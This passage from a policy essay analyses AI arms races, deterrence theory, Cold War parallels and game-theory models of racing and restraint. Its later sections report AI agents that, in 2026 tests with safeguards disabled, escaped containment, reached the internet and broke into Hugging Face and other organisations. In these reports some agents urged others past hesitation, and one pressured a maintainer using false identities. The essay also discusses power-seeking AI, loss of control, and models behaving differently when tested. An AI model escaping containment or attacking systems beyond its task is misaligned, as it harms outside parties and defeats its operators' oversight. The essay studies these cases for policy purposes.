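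The calculation also leaves out successful deterrence, the outcome its supporters most want. If Washington never raced because it expected to be attacked, no attack would take place, and the second premise would be false. Delaney discusses this possibility, and his conclusion covers threats as well as actions, but the product contains no term for it. The figure for MAIM in the broad sense should therefore be somewhat higher than 25%, by an amount that depends on how readily governments believe threats that nobody has yet carried out.

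### Prediction and recommendation

Delaney's percentages concern what states will do. Whether that would be desirable is a separate question, and the original paper conflated the two. Wildeford and Delaney criticized this in 2025 and addressed only the prediction. The commenter who defended the paper agreed that it could have been clearer, and separated MAIM as a description from MAIM as a recommendation. The description is that AI projects are vulnerable and rivals have reasons to exploit this, while the recommendation is that states should keep their projects vulnerable even when technology would allow them to protect them. An appendix adds that the paper does not advocate attacks.

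The recommendation depends on the description more than its defenders admit. Clearer warnings and better inspections are hard to object to if sabotage is coming anyway. But if sabotage is unlikely, a government that announces red lines and prepares attacks may cause the confrontation it hoped to manage. By Delaney's estimates, an effective Chinese attack is somewhat less likely than not, so Hendrycks and Khoja cannot take for granted that "it will happen regardless."

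Someone could accept the prediction but dislike the result. Delaney compares three futures. In the first, sabotage leads to a nuclear war between China and the United States. In the second, sabotage leads them to negotiate a long joint slowdown, which gives researchers time to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and the two countries share the future. In the third, China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. How one ranks these futures depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help with safety, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. For example, someone who thinks safety is nearly hopeless without a long pause may accept some missile strikes to get one, unless they expect a nuclear winter.

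A supporter of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and Chinese leaders who worry more about superintelligence. An opponent should want dispersed and protected computing, a promise of severe retaliation, and efforts to persuade China that it has nothing to fear. Delaney thinks both could support research into verification and AI safety.

Some critics propose alternatives. Abecassis keeps the threat but moves the red line to a much earlier stage, the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily than research. States would then have to give up, or at least postpone, some of the benefits of advanced AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the rivals replace threats of preventive war with restraint and assurance, together with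 resilience. Resilience is the centre of Frelinger and Mueller's plan in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026).

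## The American atomic monopoly of 1945–49 and a lead in AI

From July 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, so there was no nuclear balance yet, and it knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build its own. A country that pulled well ahead in AI would be in a similar position while its lead lasted, so these four years may be a better guide to an AI race than the stalemate that came later.

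Some people wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb. Such proposals continued after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned his speech.

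The United States government never adopted preventive war, which means starting a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger. It held back partly because the atomic monopoly gave it less power than people imagined. The country had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon judged that an atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. NSC-68, the government's main strategy paper of 1950, rejected preventive war partly for this reason and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant.

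Washington also thought it had more time. On 20 September 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets had already tested one in Kazakhstan on 29 August. Another part of the government suspected this, because an American weather aircraft had flown through the debris on 3 September. The Modern War Institute essay describes how British and American aircraft carried paper filters that trapped radioactive particles. Some senior officials did not want to believe the result until they had seen corroborating intelligence. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

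The filters worked because a nuclear explosion releases a distinctive mix of radioactive material, which the wind carries abroad. But they could detect a weapon only after it had been built and tested, so a president who favoured preventive war could not have used them to decide when to start one. The analysts whose job was to predict the date of the first Soviet bomb were wrong by almost four years. Their mistake did little harm, because the Soviet Union had very few bombs after its first successful test and the United States had far more for years afterwards.

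### Evidence of a rival's progress

The Modern War Institute essay doubts that AI will have any counterpart to the paper filters. Training a model leaves no debris in the atmosphere, and there may be no single day on which a system becomes superintelligent. People may recognise superintelligence only gradually, especially if it does not resemble human intelligence. An ambiguous test score would also be much easier for officials to dismiss than the radioactive debris, which some of them resisted as evidence.

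The essay's recent example of a surprise is the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model roughly matched the best American reasoning model then on sale. Many investors and officials had assumed that American limits on chip exports and the huge cost of training would keep Chinese companies further behind. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of the model underlying R1 cost only about $5.6 million. A week after R1's release, the chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day.

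DeepSeek had hidden very little, yet outsiders took weeks to grasp what the evidence meant. It had published the underlying model in December, with a technical report that contained the $5.6 million figure. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to monitor AI, because a military project would reveal much less. Still, the headlines exaggerated the surprise. The figure left out earlier research and experiments, and people would have been less surprised if they had looked instead at the thousands of advanced chips to which DeepSeek had access.

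This supports the main reply to the essay, that the most advanced AI needs buildings too large to hide. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about how dangerous the race is, but in her chapter Sarah Kreps suggests that an observer could follow indicators such as a project's use of computing power, its energy consumption and the test results its developers publish.

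| Evidence | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive debris | A bomb has exploded | How many more exist |
| Data centres and power use | Roughly how much computing a rival has | What the rival is using it for |
| Benchmarks | How a released model performs on a test | What unreleased models can do |
| Espionage | Plans, code and internal results | Whether the spies have seen everything |

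Computing power is an input to AI, and its relation to what the AI can do keeps changing. The same data centre can answer customers' questions or train a new model. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Counting large data centres would then miss some projects. They also point out that tests of AI are imprecise, and that the newest systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently.

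Espionage fills some of the gaps. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote the chapter after Kreps's, cites RAND's finding that leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. A foreign service that can steal a model can also learn how good it is. But espionage may again favour the more secretive country. Soviet spies followed the Manhattan Project from the inside, while the Americans had so little access to the Soviet programme that they learned of its first bomb test from the fallout.

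The other reply is that an intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in capability that an intelligence recursion would bring, should take at least months if Hendrycks and Khoja are right. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of a century of technological progress in a decade. Progress at ten times the previous pace would be hard to miss.

A rapid intelligence explosion would also make mistakes more serious. At ten times the old pace, the 25 days between the Soviet test and Truman's announcement would correspond to about eight months of progress, which is tolerable, but the CIA's forecasting error would correspond to nearly forty years. So the reply works only if a government can detect what has already happened, as the filters allowed the US to do with the Soviet test. If it has to estimate where a rival will be next year, a rapid explosion leaves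 it worse off than the CIA was in 1949, even if everyone can see that something is going on.

### Whether the lead would be decisive

The atomic monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival could stop its holder from getting its way. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the Americans had the bomb. They could have destroyed Soviet cities, but they were not willing to accept the consequences, and the Soviet army could have occupied much of Western Europe in the meantime.

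People who expect a lead in AI to bring more than the atomic monopoly did argue that an atomic bomb does not help to design the next bomb, whereas a superintelligent system could improve its successor, so its owner's lead could keep growing. If so, we can learn little from 1945–49 about the value of an AI monopoly.

Sceptics have two main objections. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom the Modern War Institute essay cites, finds that general technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through an economy, and that a country's ability to absorb them often mattered more than who invented them. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief adds that AI improves continuously, with no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. It puts the American lead over China at only two or three months. It suggests that the advantage in war may go to whoever gets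 working AI systems to the troops fastest, and the American military can take over a year to certify a model.

Ding's examples are technologies that humans had to install. AI that could do the installing would remove some of that delay, but building factories and testing weapons would still take time. The Cipher Brief essay is convincing about current AI, but its evidence, such as downloads of Chinese models and numbers of industrial robots, cannot show what would happen if one country's AI began improving itself.

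In the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues more narrowly that even enormous economic and conventional military superiority would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because AI would not make a disarming strike reliable. This is probably the best reason to doubt that an AI lead would be decisive. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, observes that leaders act on what they believe. A country may attack because it fears a disarming strike that its rival could not carry out.

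### Preventive war as a commitment problem

States that fear decline have often attacked while they still could. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that major wars usually begin when a dominant military power expects deep and inevitable decline, as Germany did before 1914 because of Russia's growth. He thinks two-power systems are more prone to such wars because a declining state has only one opponent to beat, so it may risk an attack even if it is merely equal to its rival.

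Fearon had explained the logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things both sides want, so there should always be some bargain that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that the rising state can't commit to keeping it once it is stronger.

In an invented example, two states are dividing something worth 100 a year for two years. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war fought this year, but only a 20% chance of winning one fought next year. A war gives the winner everything that remains and costs each side 20.

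If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20, or 120. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year, and only if the rising state hands over everything. Next year the rising state only has to offer what the declining state could gain by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 100 − 20, or 0. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100, so the declining state attacks.

Both states would have preferred another deal, in which the rising state gave up everything this year and half next year. The declining state would get 150 and the rising state would get 50, which is more than the 40 it can expect from a war. But nothing would oblige the rising state to hand over the half when next year comes. Neither side has misjudged the other's strength or intentions.

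Either of two changes to the example would prevent the war. If the declining state's chance were going to fall only to 50%, waiting would be worth up to 130, so it would keep the peace. It would also wait if war cost more than 40 instead of 20. In an AI race, the first change corresponds to a lead that is not decisive, and the second to a leader with nuclear weapons.

In 1945–49, the United States had a reason for preventive war because its atomic monopoly was about to end, whereas in AI the country that is behind has the stronger reason, because the leader's advantage might become permanent. The closer parallel is therefore the Soviet Union in 1945. Stalin did not attack the United States but ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, using what his spies had stolen. That is mildly encouraging, but he had no practical way to strike laboratories in New Mexico, and a country that falls behind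 in AI today may have both hackers and long-range missiles.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state with a lead in AI would use it against its rivals, because the rivals have nuclear weapons and politicians do not believe in superintelligence. On the nuclear objection, they cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash about the risks of preventive attack in the race for advanced AI. They add that leaders who do not believe in superintelligence are also less likely to worry about losing control of the technology.

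In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman assume, as advocates of racing usually do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage and that governments know this. They argue that rivals would then have a strong reason to attack before the race is over, and that a system powerful enough to overwhelm a foreign state may also escape its owner's control or let the owner's government crush opposition at home. They conclude that a country that races for security defeats its own purpose.

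Someone who thinks AI will bring only a modest advantage avoids this problem, but also loses the main reason to race. Anyone determined to race has to believe that the advantage will be decisive and that rivals will not realise this in time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came close to this position in 2024. He argued that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down for safety when it mattered and to negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would not launch a preventive war first. They also doubt that Washington would use its lead for safety, and a lead of only two or three months would leave little time to do so.

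### The case for moving faster

Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the risky period is the long one before artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can reason and plan across many fields, because nobody then knows what anyone else has. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty about each other led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away and would prefer to reach it sooner.

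She also argues that AGI itself could reduce misunderstanding. Most crises escalate, she says, because each government misreads the other's signals and limits. AGI could predict how an opponent would interpret a blockade or what sanctions would do to its economy. If the rivals' systems shared some assumptions and methods, their governments would at least be arguing from similar forecasts. This would not require a UN-run AGI, which she considers unrealistic.

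The argument depends on governments being able to see what their rivals are doing. Kreps assumes moderate transparency, enough for governments to follow each other's training scale and test results. She concedes that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress is at a disadvantage if its rival does not. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would increase secrecy. If they are right, moving faster would remove the transparency that the argument relies on to make moving faster safe.

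Her Cold War example also fits the argument less well than it first appears. The United States had the bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union had it by 1949. The worst crisis came in 1962, when each government knew that the other had nuclear weapons but not how much it would risk. Uncertainty about a rival's intentions can therefore persist after a technology has arrived and everyone knows who has it.

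The commitment problem is even harder for Kreps to answer, because it does not come from ignorance. The declining state in the example above attacks knowing the odds perfectly. Better information would prevent wars that start from false alarms, possibly many of them, but it would also show a country that is falling behind exactly how far behind it is and how soon the gap will close for good or become permanent. If Washington had known in 1946 that the Soviet bomb was three years away, Groves would have had a stronger case.

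Brundage opposes speed for a different reason. He argues that competition already pushes companies to cut corners, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they may relax their safeguards if others do. Developers once held finished models back for months, but now give outside testers days or weeks. He expected that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable task on a computer better and more cheaply than people. On that timetable Kreps's long ambiguous period would hardly exist, but people would also have very little time to learn how to control such AI.

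### Losing control, and a race between two states

In earlier arms races, a country risked being overtaken or starting a war. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race adds a third danger, that the winner loses control of the superintelligence it has built. A state with a decisive lead could put itself at the top of a hierarchy of states, but if the superintelligence escaped control, it would be at the top instead.

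Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to take the risk of power-seeking AI seriously. Training rewards a system for doing what its trainers want but doesn't reveal why the system does it, so a system with quite different goals may behave well until it is in use. Almost any goal is easier for a system to reach if it has more resources and isn't switched off. Humans and AI could even face a security dilemma of their own, in which people fear that the AI will take over and the AI expects them to shut it down. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues accept that the likelihood is still controversial.

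An AI race raises the chance of a disaster by taking time and people away from safety research, and a disaster would harm the loser as well as the winner. That shared danger might restrain both sides, and a small game with invented payoffs illustrates when it would.

Two states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 60. If anyone races, there is a chance *r* of a catastrophe that costs both states 100. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, and if both race, each has an even chance. One state's expected payoffs are:

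| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | −100r |
| Race | 100 − 200r | 50 − 150r |

For example, a lone racer gets 100 with probability 1 − *r* and −100 with probability *r*, which comes to 100 − 200*r*. With particular values of *r*, the payoffs are:

| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
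| 10% | 80 | 60 | 35 | −10 |
| 20% | 60 | 60 | 20 | −20 |
| 30% | 40 | 60 | 5 | −30 |
| 50% | 0 | 60 | −25 | −50 |

If its rival holds back, a state does better by racing only when the risk of catastrophe, *r*, is below 20%, because 100 − 200*r* must be greater than 60. If the rival races, racing is still the better choice at any risk short of certainty, because 50 − 150*r* is greater than −100*r* whenever *r* is below 1. Holding back would not protect the state from a catastrophe that its rival may cause, and would give up any chance of winning.

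Below a 20% risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each state races whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Above 20%, joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. At a 30% risk, a state should race if it thinks there is more than a 36% chance that its rival will. At a 50% risk, that threshold rises to about 71%. A larger shared danger therefore makes restraint easier, but only for states that have some reason to trust each other.

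If a government cannot tell whether its rival is holding back, it may still put the chance that the rival will race at 36% or more, however much it fears a catastrophe. Talk of winning a race can raise that estimate. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they think an American campaign to beat China could provoke it into trying. In the game at 30% risk, a rise in the expected chance of a Chinese race from 30% to 40% would be enough to change Washington's best choice, and Beijing may reason in the same way about Washington.

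Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar division with a more general model. In their version someone always builds AGI, and the choice is between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Let *A* be the value of being first, *B* the value of being second, *c* the shared cost of haste and *x* the chance that a country at the normal pace still beats one that has accelerated. Haste pays against a restrained rival when

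**(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c**

If *A* is 100, *B* is 0 and *x* is 10%, the left-hand side is 40. If the country in second place can still get 60, the figure falls to 16. So it matters a lot whether the lead would be decisive. If the Cipher Brief essay is right that followers will share most of the benefits, a fairly small danger is enough to make restraint stable.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation can then last because a country that breaks the agreement loses the steady returns from ordinary AI. But those returns matter less as AGI gets closer. When it is likely to arrive in the next round, the condition for cooperation is almost the same as in the one-shot game. So an agreement that has worked for years could still fail shortly before AGI arrives, when failure would do the most harm.

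Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his basic game between the United States and China, cooperation brings the most economic growth, yet each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Under MAIM, by contrast, the threat of sabotage is supposed to keep the peace. Root finds that new "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make matters worse. Repeating the game also makes them worse, though it can help in Abraham and colleagues' model. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control. This agrees with the upper and lower parts of the illustrative table, although Root's states have a more hostile option than racing.

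### The suicide region

An essay from the Lowy Institute describes a bleaker situation, which it calls the "suicide region", where Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but race anyway because each fears the other more than the technology. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the source of the earlier formula for a nuclear first strike, formalizes a similar idea. In that formula, an attacker who loses 10 by attempting a strike, loses another 1,000 if it fails and has a 90% chance of success needs a prize of about 122 before the strike is worthwhile.

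Because the loser of Tan's AI race shares any catastrophe with the winner, a state that compares leading with following finds the expected damage on both sides of the comparison, where it cancels out. With *I* for the cost of the attempt and π now standing for the chance that the AI is safe, the state launches once the prize exceeds

**V = I / π**

With the same numbers, that is only about 11. Between 11 and 122, the state launches its AI even though doing so has a negative expected value. If the damage doubles to 2,000, the lower limit stays at 11 and the upper limit rises to 233, so a worse catastrophe widens this range without deterring anyone.

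The illustrative game contains a region like this. Once *r* passes one third, both states can expect to lose by racing, yet each would lose more by holding back alone. When *r* is 50%, the expected payoff is −25 for racing and −50 for holding back alone. But the table also includes a payoff of 60 for joint restraint, and Tan's comparison has no equivalent, because his follower gets its payoff after the leader has launched. Tan acknowledges this difference. Abraham and colleagues model countries that can still choose whether to race, while he models a race already underway.

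The Lowy essay therefore goes too far when it treats guaranteed defeat as the only alternative to racing. A state faces that choice when its rival is certain to launch. Until then, both can wait, and in Tan's own model waiting makes the AI much more likely to be safe, because it allows more time for research. Suppose the probability that the AI is safe after t years of research is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of learning. With an invented λ of 0.5 a year, that probability is 39% after one year and 92% after five. Two states that both launch after one year give up most of that improvement for an even chance of winning.

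A state may also trust its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose, in the illustrative game, that it puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it wins and 40% if its rival does. Racing alone is now worth 80 to it, more than the 60 from joint restraint. If the rival races, it can expect 20 from racing too and −40 from holding back. If the rival likewise trusts itself more, neither will hold back, even though each considers the other's project reckless. Tan calls this added incentive the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the feared catastrophe, so the people most worried about the danger may be the most eager to win the race.

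Tan's remedies change the payoffs: a developer could face heavy liability for launching unsafe AI, or the winner could promise to share the prize. With the numbers above, sharing works only if the loser receives about 48% of the prize. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that such remedies need someone to enforce them, and no world government exists. It proposes a voluntary scheme that would use gains from the race to fund faster progress in safety. But a country that expects to win has an obvious reason not to join, and a promise to share the prize afterwards is the kind of promise that Fearon's rising state cannot make credible.

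Rendall and colleagues favour developing better safety methods and giving them away, which a country can do alone. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so countries have the same motive to share AI safety methods.

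In the illustrative game, sharing safety research has a drawback. If both states are racing, better safety methods that cut the risk from 30% to 10% raise each one's expected payoff from 5 to 35. But if both are holding back at 30%, the same improvement makes racing the better choice again, and each ends up with 35 instead of 60. The game exaggerates the problem by assuming that nothing else changes when the two countries share research. In practice, sharing might also make each more confident that the other is holding back. That confidence would help to preserve restraint only if the risk stayed above 20%, because below that level each state would race however much it trusted the other.

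## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the problem of attribution

A threat to retaliate deters an attacker only if the victim can find out who attacked. This is fairly easy with a ballistic missile. Satellites detect the heat of the launch, radar follows the flight, and analysts can trace the missile's path back to a silo or a stretch of ocean. Only a few governments own long-range nuclear missiles, and each allows very few people to fire them.

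Attackers usually break into a network through other people's computers, which they have rented or hijacked, often in several countries. The last address in the victim's records may therefore belong to a bystander. The attackers may use tools that anyone can download, and a careful attacker can leave traces that point to someone else. The victim may also take months to notice the intrusion. Because of these difficulties, attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack and on whose orders, is its own speciality within computer security.

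### Machines, organisations and orders

A government that wants to punish an intrusion needs to know which machines it came from, which organisation was running them, and who gave the order. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper on cyber operations that AI initiates, draws nearly the same distinctions and stresses that answering one of these questions does not settle the others. It cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide by legal experts to how international law applies in cyberspace. Under the manual, the fact that an operation came from a government's own network is usually not enough on its own to blame that government, because an outsider may have taken the network over.

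The order is often the hardest part to prove. The same paper gives the example of China, where no public record shows how hacking orders pass through the Ministry of State Security and the armed forces. An American advisory could identify the group behind an operation but not the commander who authorised it. Governments can also create this gap on purpose. *Honing Cyber Attribution* examines states that hide their part in an attack by having non-state hackers carry it out.

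In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) described attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty. They objected to the common view that it is a technical problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve, and concluded that "attribution is what states make of it". How much uncertainty a government removes depends on its skill, the time it has and how much it cares about the answer.

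Jon Lindsay argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that deterrence would fail against minor cyberattacks but work against the ones that matter most. Hackers can stay anonymous in small attacks because nobody will spend much on finding them. An attack on something a state values highly is harder to carry out without mistakes, and it gives the victim more reason to investigate and punish. His argument assumes that whoever is responsible for a serious attack chose the target and knew how much it mattered.

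### Nine days in July

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, an intruder took over parts of its production systems and copied some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole campaign to a system of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own by operating software. The company did not know which model the agents ran on. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), it had gone to the FBI without knowing "who, or what" had attacked it. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that such a victim may have to notify clients, insurers and the authorities before it can tell whether a criminal gang, a foreign state or a laboratory was responsible.

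The laboratory was OpenAI, which did not know it either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July its security staff stopped a test of how well its models could hack, after an alert about unusual activity in its research network. At that point they saw no connection with Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the connection emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and said so publicly the next day. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*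 (2026), the software developer Simon Willison highlighted the oddest part, that OpenAI learned it was the attacker by contacting the victim for help.

Hugging Face had a server name, which was a good clue to the machine but didn't prove who was responsible, because somebody could have hijacked the server. OpenAI had the files but did not know where they belonged. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing evidence, because each wanted the answer and trusted the other enough to share what it had. A government that has just been attacked can't expect its main suspect to share evidence in this way.

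Other cases from the same period took longer to become public. An AI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, going back to April. AI Central's *Agents Attack* adds that Meta disclosed its own containment failure. The table also includes two suspected Chinese operations, discussed below.

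| Case | Act | What happened later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | The government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
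| GTG-1002 | Detected in mid-September 2025 | Anthropic blamed a Chinese state group in November | About 2 months |
| Taiwanese government systems | Early July 2026 | A security firm published its findings on 12 August; Taipei named nobody | About 5 weeks |

These delays are not all comparable, because some end when an investigator worked out who was responsible and others when somebody chose to reveal it, possibly long after finding out. A state with a secure second strike could wait out even the longest of them, but a victim in the middle of a confrontation may have to act before it knows who attacked it.

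### Attacks that nobody ordered

About 1,200 agents took part in the exchanges that led to the Hugging Face break-in, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had given them hacking problems to solve and switched off some safeguards so that the test would show what the models could do. It had also tried to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents went to Hugging Face looking for help with the test, but OpenAI had not told them to attack it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

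The agents gave orders to one another. One told the others to hold off while it prepared to copy a dataset, and they waited. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this went beyond its task. It hesitated until a fellow agent posted a go-ahead and set a six-minute deadline, so tracing the order for that step would lead to a piece of software.

This is a new difficulty for deterrence, and better attribution does not remove it. Deterrence works only on somebody who weighs the gain from an attack against the likely retaliation, and nobody at OpenAI did so. The attack would have gone ahead even if *a*, the chance of identification in the deterrence condition, had been 1 and Hugging Face had been certain to identify OpenAI within the hour.

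OpenAI had some warning, though. In late May an internal team noticed that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. So people at OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving but not whom they would attack, which is closer to carelessness than to aggression.

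Legal responsibility is also hard to assign. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that Britain's 1990 computer misuse statute may not clearly cover someone who negligently releases a system that does the damage. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) identifies a similar gap for operations by states, since the law of war assumes a human operator.

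The threat of retaliation can still deter carelessness. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an owner must spend 5 to contain its agents properly, and that without containment there is a 10% chance that they attack someone. The victim has an 80% chance of identifying the owner and, having done so, a 50% chance of retaliating, which would cost the owner 200. Without containment, the owner's expected loss is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 200, or 8, so containment is worth the money. But an owner who puts the chance of an attack at 2% expects to lose only 1.6 and will not pay. The threat influences owners who already take the danger seriously, and before July 2026 even a leading laboratory had underestimated the danger.

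### How often agents attack without being asked

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has measured such behaviour in a fully simulated environment. The Next Web reported in September 2026, in "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests", that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. These supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others will install, hit targets outside the assigned task. The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off.

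Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that in an earlier set of tests, in July, agents took unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Here too the testers had disabled some safeguards, and they had given the agents internet access.

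Both results come from tests designed to show the most a model might do, so they do not measure how often the products people use fail. A comparison of two models is also weak evidence of a trend. But the test conditions may be more realistic for war than they seem. A military hacking unit would also have to remove a model's refusals, because a model that declined to hack would be useless to it. The unit would presumably add its own controls, and the tests do not measure how good those would be.

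In October 2026 three American agencies published voluntary guidance that treats such events as a separate category, "control incidents", in which neither an operator nor an adversary directed the agent. The category helps an owner who can examine its own systems, but a victim sees only the intrusion, so a control incident at a foreign laboratory may look just like an attack by a foreign government.

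### When a state is behind the agents

In other cases, people did give the orders. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its model Claude for espionage, and it judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) reports that AI carried out between 80 and 90% of the tactical work, while humans selected the targets. Because humans made that choice, there was someone to deter.

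Anthropic could investigate because the hackers were using its service, but several security researchers complained that its report left out the technical details others would need to check it. Governments often face the same complaint. The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* observes that states tend to base their accusations on intelligence they won't publish, which leaves lasting doubts about how they reached them. Hackers can also avoid being seen by an AI company if they run models on their own machines, where no outsider can read the instructions. Il Foglio mentions a North Korean group that does this.

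The attack on Taiwan in July 2026 falls somewhere between GTG-1002 and Hugging Face. Over four days, agents built on freely available software mapped 21 government systems and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Researchers suspect hackers with links to China. AI Central reports that the agents, after breaking into their main targets, moved on by themselves to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

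Someone presumably ordered the campaign, but perhaps not the part that a government would find most alarming. If Taiwan or the United States had threatened to retaliate for an intrusion at a nuclear agency, the attackers could have crossed that line without deciding to. The victim would then have to choose between punishing a step that nobody intended and letting the threat lose credibility. Taipei confirmed the intrusion in mid-August but accused no one.

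Real accidents also make it easier for governments to lie about deliberate attacks. Before 2026, a state whose servers had attacked a neighbour could hardly have blamed its software. Now it can cite OpenAI's account of an accident, which was true. A victim that cannot rule out an accident will be slower to retaliate, which lowers *w*, the chance of retaliation, even when the victim is certain which machine and organisation the attack came from.

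Punishing every attack regardless of orders would stop states from escaping punishment by falsely claiming they gave no order, but it could also weaken deterrence. A threat deters a state because the state expects to be better off if it refrains. In the earlier sabotage example, with *a* and *w* both at 0.8, the expected cost of attacking was 128 against a gain of 100. Suppose a state also faces a 20% chance of the same punishment when it has ordered nothing, because one of its agents may escape or a third party may frame it. Its expected cost is then 40 even if it refrains. Ordering the attack adds only 88, which is less than the gain of 100, so deterrence fails even though the punishment is as severe as before.

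### The case for optimism about attribution

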